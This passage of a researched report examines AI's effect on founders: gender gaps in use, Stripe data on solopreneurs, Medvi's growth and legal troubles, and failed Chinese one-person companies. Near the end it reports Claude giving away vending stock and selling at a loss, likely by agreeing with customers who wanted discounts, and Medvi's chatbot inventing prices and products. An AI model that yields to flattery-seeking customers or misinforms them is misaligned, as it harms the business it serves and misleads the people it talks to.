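Equal access does not seem to close the gender gap in AI use. Otis and colleagues used data from two studies that gave men and women the same chance to use AI tools, and women were still less likely to use them. Both studies were in Kenya, according to The Great Gender Divergence, a blog on gender and society. One was the experiment with 640 small-business owners, and the other involved 17,541 Facebook users.

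Rules and attitudes may explain part of the remaining gender gap in AI use. The blog describes a Norwegian study in which banning AI created a large gender gap in use, and Malik and colleagues cite research suggesting that women are more likely than men to see using AI as cutting corners. These factors may matter less for founders, who have no teacher or boss to forbid AI, though their clients may disapprove of it.

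More recent evidence suggests a smaller gap. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) finds that women in 35 European countries were 4.1 percentage points less likely than men to use generative AI at work. The gap remained between men and women in the same occupations with similar tasks, and it was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI. But the study also cites Bick and colleagues (2026), who found much smaller gaps by late 2025, which may only mean that women started using AI later.

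Most of this research covers employees and students, so it doesn't provide a reliable figure for founders. If women founders do use AI less, they could miss some of its benefits, but there is little sign that they benefit less when they use it. In the Kenyan experiment, the adviser's effect on business performance did not clearly differ between men and women.

### Stripe's data on one-person businesses

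Payment records avoid one weakness of surveys because they show what customers actually paid. Stripe processes online payments for millions of businesses. In *The age of the solopreneur*, three of its staff, Tedeschi, Rama and Cruickshank (2026), argue that one-person businesses are multiplying, that more of them earn a substantial income, and that AI is one reason. They use "solopreneur" to mean the owner of a business with no employees.

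The number of American solopreneurs with annual revenue above $1 million doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million nearly tripled, according to Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?*, which reports on a Wall Street Journal story about Stripe's analysis. There are now thousands of million-dollar solopreneurs, but even 10,000 would be only about one in 3,000 of the country's businesses without employees. Someone with $1 million in sales may also spend most of it on advertising, contractors and AI, leaving much less as profit.

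Older comparisons can be misleading. Until 2022, the Census Bureau counted any business with revenue above certain thresholds as an employer, even if its owner reported no employees. When the bureau raised those thresholds, the recorded number of high-earning solo businesses jumped, although the businesses had not changed. Growth since 2023 does not include that jump.

But Tedeschi and colleagues acknowledge that Stripe can't tell which of the businesses that sign up have employees, so the count of million-dollar solopreneurs probably also depends on other data or assumptions. In Stripe's records, businesses of all sizes are growing faster after joining than earlier entrants did. Those that joined in 2025 were about 30 percent more likely to take in $1 million within a year than those that joined in 2023, and about three times as likely as those that joined in 2019. Some of this increase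 could come from established companies moving to Stripe from another payment service, since they would reach $1 million quickly without being new.

The evidence for a link to AI is weaker still. Tedeschi and colleagues point to the recent boom in business applications, mostly from people unlikely to hire staff. They found no new subsidy that would explain it, unlike in 2020, when pandemic loans gave people a reason to register. Registrations also rose in Australia, Finland and France. The AI Daily Brief's *AI Is Making One-Person Million-Dollar Companies More Common* (2026) summarises the rest of the argument, in which AI replaces a technical co-founder or a first salesperson. The share of new Stripe sign-ups influenced by AI has also quadrupled. That suggests more founders consult AI when they choose a payment service, but not that AI increases their revenue.

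The same newsletter describes an analysis by the economist Liya Palagashvili, who found that solo business applications had risen nearly 27 percent since early 2024 in the sectors that use AI most, but hardly at all in construction and wholesale trade. This is better evidence of AI's effect than the national total but, as with Gallacher's comparison of sectors, it is hard to separate that effect from the effect of remote work.

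### Higher revenue at the top, lower in the middle

Stripe also runs Atlas, a service that helps founders set up companies. *Solo founding is at an all-time high* (Carey, 2026) reports that people without a co-founder started 63 percent of the corporations formed through Atlas in the second quarter of 2026. Unlike solopreneurs, these "solo founders" may have employees.

The median solo-founded startup from 2025 earned 23 percent less in its first six months than the median one from 2024. The revenue needed to reach the top tenth rose 19 percent. Four years ago, founders at that level earned 34 times as much as the median founder, and in 2025 they earned 61 times as much.

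The median could have fallen without any founder becoming worse off. Cheap AI tools may have drawn in more founders with low revenue, as the simple entry model predicts. More competition could also have lowered the median. But adding low-revenue founders can't explain the rise at the top, because it would lower that figure too. The strongest new solo founders seem to be earning more than their predecessors did.

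Carey also looked at solo startups from 2022 and 2023 and found that those whose products depended on AI models earned almost twice as much revenue as the others by the two-year mark. The advantage ran from about the median to the 95th percentile and nearly disappeared at the 99th, so a few huge successes don't account for it. But these founders were selling AI products during an AI boom, so their results don't show what a founder with an ordinary product would gain by using AI internally.

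Gusto sells payroll services and Stripe sells payment services, so both benefit when people start businesses, and Stripe also benefits when those businesses sell more. The claims they emphasise therefore call for caution. Their less flattering results, such as Gusto's 3 percent figure and the fall in median revenue at Atlas, are harder to dismiss as marketing.

### Time saved and money earned

The surveys are good evidence of which tasks founders give to AI and whether they find it useful, but not of how the same founders would have done without it. Gusto found that 18 percent of new businesses that used AI in their operations had venture capital or angel funding, compared with 9 percent of those that didn't. Software startups are more likely both to use AI and to seek investors, so the difference could exist even if AI helped nobody raise money.

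Some measured results fit reports that AI saves time. Half of the owners Gusto surveyed said AI made starting a business faster or cheaper, and Cao and Bhatia found that products launched about 16 percent sooner in categories where founders probably used AI builders most. Startups that were taught at INSEAD where to use AI completed 12 percent more tasks.

The match is much weaker for profits, partly because saved time raises income only if the owner can use it profitably. Suppose AI saves a hairdresser five hours of messages and bookkeeping a week. If she has been turning clients away, she can see five more at $30 each and take in another $150, but if she already has free slots most afternoons, she earns nothing extra. The women in the foundation's survey spent an average of 18 hours a week caring for others, so many may have used the saved time at home, a benefit that doesn't appear in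 any measure of sales.

Founders can also save time on a decision and still make a bad one. The Kenyan owners could get a list of promotions in seconds, and some might well have reported that the adviser saved them hours of planning. Yet average profits barely changed, and the weaker half did worse than similar owners without the adviser.

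## Case reports of one-person companies and of AI running a business

Surveys and payment records cover thousands of businesses but rarely show how any one of them works. News reports about individual founders give more detail, including which skills a founder already had and which jobs they paid other companies to do.

### The prediction of a one-person billion-dollar company

In early 2024, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told an interviewer that he and other technology executives were betting on when the first "one-person billion-dollar company" would appear. He thought AI had made such a company possible. Fortune (2024) describes it as a company that reaches a billion-dollar valuation without its founder hiring anyone.

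By that definition, nobody seems to have done it yet. The best-known candidate is Medvi, a Los Angeles company that sells weight-loss drugs online. The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, reports sales of $401 million in 2025, Medvi's first full year, and projected sales of $1.8 billion in 2026. The New York Times saw the company's accounts. But Medvi has two employees, founder Matthew Gallagher and his brother Elliot, and also uses contractors. It has no official valuation and has never raised outside money.

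The $1.8 billion is a forecast of sales, which can be very different from a company's value. To reach it, Medvi would have to average $4.9 million in sales a day. In the spring, Gallagher put its sales at more than $3 million a day. Medvi's net profit in 2025 was $65 million, so a value of $1 billion would be about 15 times its profit. Investors sometimes pay that much for a fast-growing company, though Medvi's legal problems would deter some.

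Altman was less strict, and told the New York Times that he appeared to have won the bet. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026), an economics blog post, also counts Medvi as fulfilling the prediction, because its two workers are so closely related. But *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup*, from the research firm Forrester, concludes that the story looks worse on closer inspection.

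### What Gallagher brought and what he bought

Gallagher started Medvi in two months and spent $20,000 on software and the first month of marketing. He used ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to help build the website. He also used image and video generators to make advertisements and a chatbot to answer customers. Medvi opened in September 2024, gained 300 customers in its first month and had 250,000 by the end of 2025.

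Two companies, CareValidate and OpenLoop Health, provided Medvi's doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance for a fee, so AI did not do the medical work. Hims & Hers, an established rival, had 2,442 employees and revenue of $2.4 billion in 2025, or about $1 million per employee. Medvi's revenue per employee was about $200 million if one counts only the two brothers. Much of that gap is probably because other companies employ the people who do Medvi's work.

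Gallagher relied on people more as the company grew. The chatbot sometimes made up prices, which he honoured, and told customers that Medvi sold hair-loss drugs when it didn't. When customers wanted to talk to a person, it transferred them to his own phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls before connecting Medvi to the two medical platforms' customer service. He also replaced an online legal service with a law firm and AI accounting tools with an accounting firm, and hired agencies to buy advertisements and two contract engineers.

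He also had unusual experience. He taught himself to code as a boy, built websites for local businesses as a teenager, and sold a web-hosting business at 18. Kobie Fuller, an investor who has advised him, thinks his knowledge of both marketing and AI made him well suited to this kind of company.

Gallagher's previous startup sold watches by subscription, employed 60 people and never made a profit. The contrast with Medvi is hard to attribute to AI alone, even though the founder is the same, because he also switched from watches to a drug that millions of people already wanted, and he could now rent a whole medical operation.

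### Regulators and lawsuits

Part of Medvi's growth came from a legal exception that was already narrowing. Its best-known products are compounded versions of semaglutide and tirzepatide, the active ingredients in Wegovy and Zepbound. A pharmacy mixes a compounded drug itself, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve the product. American law generally forbids copies of approved drugs but allows compounding in some circumstances, such as a shortage. Buntz (2026), in *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*, notes that the FDA declared the tirzepatide shortage over in December 2024 and the semaglutide shortage over in February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was not a copy. In April 2026, the FDA said such a product might still be a copy unless the prescriber documented why a particular patient needed the added ingredient.

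The FDA sent Medvi a warning letter on 20 February 2026, six weeks before the New York Times profile. It objected that a Medvi website falsely suggested that Medvi compounded the drugs itself, and that phrases such as "same active ingredient as Wegovy" implied official approval. The agency sent 30 letters to sellers of such drugs that day, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA ramps up crackdown on GLP-1 drug compounding*, and Moon, Alkire and Close list Medvi among the recipients. Medvi replied that the website belonged to a marketing affiliate and that it had never received a letter from the FDA, although the FDA had addressed the letter to Medvi, LLC.

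AI also made misleading advertisements cheap to produce. Gallagher acknowledged that Medvi's first website used before-and-after photos from the web with the faces changed. In April 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active advertisements for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many of them in the names of doctors who apparently didn't exist, including a "Professor Albust Dongledore". Gallagher told Business Insider that affiliates placed "maybe 30%" of Medvi's advertising. He said the company's policy is to label AI-generated doctors or not use them, and that it works to take down affiliates' advertisements that break this rule.

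Customers have also gone to court. In a complaint against OpenLoop and a pharmacy, the law firm Chimicles (2026) describes a client who bought tirzepatide pills through Medvi. It alleges that the pills can't work because digestion destroys the drug before it reaches the blood. Medvi is not a defendant in that case, but a separate lawsuit, filed in California in March 2026, accuses it of benefiting from affiliates' spam. That suit seeks $1,000 per email on behalf of at least 100,000 people. At one email each, the total would be at least $100 million, more than Medvi's profit in 2025. A court may reject these allegations.

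### Smaller companies with few or no staff

Most reported cases are much smaller than Medvi. *AI把创业门槛降到最低* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese account of a July 2026 Wall Street Journal story, describes four founders who started alone. *AI may be helping more people start their own businesses* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes TurboAI, which two college students started.

| Founder | Product | Started | Employees | Result |
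|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Broca | AI tools for founders | December 2025 | None | Expects $10 million in revenue in 2026 |
| Claire Vo | App for planning new products | Late 2023 | None for nine months, then an engineer | Expects at least $1 million in profit in 2026 |
| Rudy Arora and Sarthak Dhawan (TurboAI) | Flashcards and quizzes from lecture notes | 2024 | 13 | About $1 million a month |
| Troy Johnston | App for using credit card benefits | Not reported | None | About $3,000 a month in profit |
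| Samir Ahmad | Coaching and consulting | 2024 | None | Wound down within months |

Broca's revenue does not show how much he earns. Globes' *עלייתן של חברות מיליון הדולר שמעסיקות עובד אחד בלבד* (2026), an Israeli reprint of the Wall Street Journal story, also reports that he has 10,000 paying customers and expects $10 million in revenue this year. But he lost money on many of those customers because he paid Anthropic for each request Claude handled, and he later switched to free Chinese models. He has also raised $30 million from investors. His customers are founders, so his sales are evidence that people will pay for help starting a business, and they may pay whether or not the business succeeds.

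Vo was a full-time technology executive when she built her app by copying and pasting from ChatGPT. She charged $1 a month at first, and people downloaded the app thousands of times within weeks. AI now handles marketing, sales and customer support. But Vo thinks her contacts and reputation in the industry were the key, and that people overstate how easy AI made it. Her company, ChatPRD, also appears in International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026), an article about founders who give agents jobs such as answering sales emails and monitoring finances.

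TurboAI's founders began with less than $300. They later raised $750,000 but have preferred not to spend it because the company is profitable. Arora, one of the founders, estimates that the company would have needed more than 100 employees two and a half years earlier. This is a guess about a hypothetical company, but it is consistent with the smaller teams that Kim and Koning found at AI-native startups.

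Johnston's $3,000 a month is $36,000 a year, a useful second income but a low one if it is a programmer's only income. He worries that other people can use AI to copy his app as easily as he built it. Ahmad left Verizon after almost 20 years to start his consultancy. He used AI to write his business plan and help with the marketing, but has since taken a full-time job at a utility company.

### Five founders in China

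*跟风“一人公司”* (2026), published in June on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports interviews with five people who tried to build one-person companies with AI. Only one of them was making a living from it.

Chen Hao, a product manager in Hangzhou, volunteered for redundancy and made four products in two months. He built a demonstration website in two hours, a task that used to take him a month. He did no marketing, nobody used the products, and his company's account fell to 986 yuan, or about $140. The business has earned him a little over 2,000 yuan in total, compared with 30,000 a month in his old job.

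A software architect in Chengdu who goes by Gao Laozhuang pays 150 yuan a month for ChatGPT, while a marketer would cost 7,000 or 8,000. But Gao's first two products attracted no users, and the company had earned nothing since January. Gao was working nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and had come to think that starting a company with partners might be better.

Zhou Sefu, a former writer of exhibition labels, spent two weeks building a stock-picking tool before learning that there was no public feed of live Chinese share prices. Getting reliable access to foreign AI models took almost another month because the suppliers kept blocking the accounts. Zhou also abandoned several other products that added little to an existing model. When building a product takes so little effort, it is tempting to skip the hour of research that would show the project isn't worth starting.

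The fourth founder, a programmer in Shenzhen with ten years' experience, did find customers but had trouble getting paid. One client cancelled a 100,000-yuan project after paying a deposit of 20,000. Another never formally accepted the software the programmer had built for making AI-generated dramas, and still owed the final payment. AI could write scripts and generate images, but it could not help the programmer judge which clients would pay. The programmer has gone back to working for an employer.

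Cheng Laolang, who had worked in corporate training for ten years, was earning about 20,000 yuan a month, slightly less than before. He thinks most of the failed founders he has met believed too much in their product and understood too little about the market.

At least three of the five had worked in technology, so a lack of technical skill doesn't explain most of these results. Finding people who would pay was harder, and most of the additional apps in the app stores also seem to fail at this. Vo already knew potential customers, and Gallagher knew how to advertise.

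### Why these stories don't give a success rate

Reporters write about founders whose results are surprising. The Chinese article was meant to test the hype about one-person companies, so there was a reason to look for disappointed founders, just as there was a reason to look for successful ones for the American articles. A consultant who uses AI and earns about as much as the year before is unlikely to appear in either group.

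The case reports omit the number of people who tried. One San Francisco accelerator for solo technology founders recently had 4,500 applicants for ten places. Suppose nine of the ten founders it accepted build million-dollar companies and newspapers profile all nine. Readers would learn nothing about the other 4,491 applicants, and the profiles would be the same if 45,000 people had applied.

Cheng's estimate is the closest thing to a success rate in these reports. Of the 50 or 60 AI one-person companies he has come across, he thinks about 20 percent (ten or twelve) earn their founder a living and fewer than 10 percent (at most five) match the founder's old salary. But these are one person's contacts, and many of the companies may be only a few months old. Cheng also believes that the successful founders would have succeeded without AI, though he has no way to know this.

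Selection also makes it hard to tell why some founders succeed. Vo credits her contacts, and she may be right. But contacts were not enough for Ahmad, who had spent two decades in a large company, or for the Shenzhen programmer, who found early clients through an online community. To measure how much contacts help, a researcher would need to know how many founders failed among those who had them and those who didn't.

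The single case of Medvi is evidence that a company with two employees can sell $401 million of goods in a year if other firms do much of the work.

### When AI runs the business itself

Andy Tang, a partner at the venture capital firm Draper Associates, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that agents might one day create "founderless unicorn companies", meaning startups worth at least $1 billion with no founder.

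On a much smaller scale, Anthropic gave its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 full control of a vending business in its San Francisco office in 2025. Claude sold some items at a loss and gave others away, and the business soon began losing money, according to an article in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East by the researchers who ran the Kenyan experiment.

A model that can do university mathematics can work out that a drink costing the shop $2 should not sell for $1.80. The difficulty may have been refusing customers, because LLMs tend to agree with the people they talk to, and customers want discounts. Selling more drinks at that price increases the loss. Medvi's chatbot also got prices wrong, but Gallagher could find the errors, decide whether to honour the prices and adjust the system. Before the launch, he had tested the chatbot by asking for lasagne recipes, and stopping it from giving them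 took some work.

Agents have improved so much since Sonnet 3.7 that its losses are weak evidence about how Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra would do. A current model might well run the same shop at a profit. Running the shop would still be a narrower job than founding a company, because Anthropic had already chosen the business and its location, and the customers worked in the building. The Chinese founders had most trouble with the decisions that come before running a business, such as what to sell and to whom.

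A founder also remains responsible for what the software does. Regulators and customers directed their complaints to Medvi and its partners, regardless of whether a person or AI had written the advertisements. Reading 5,000 advertisements at one a minute would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, and new ones could appear in the meantime. A founder with no staff can use AI to check them, but must then decide how far to trust its checks.
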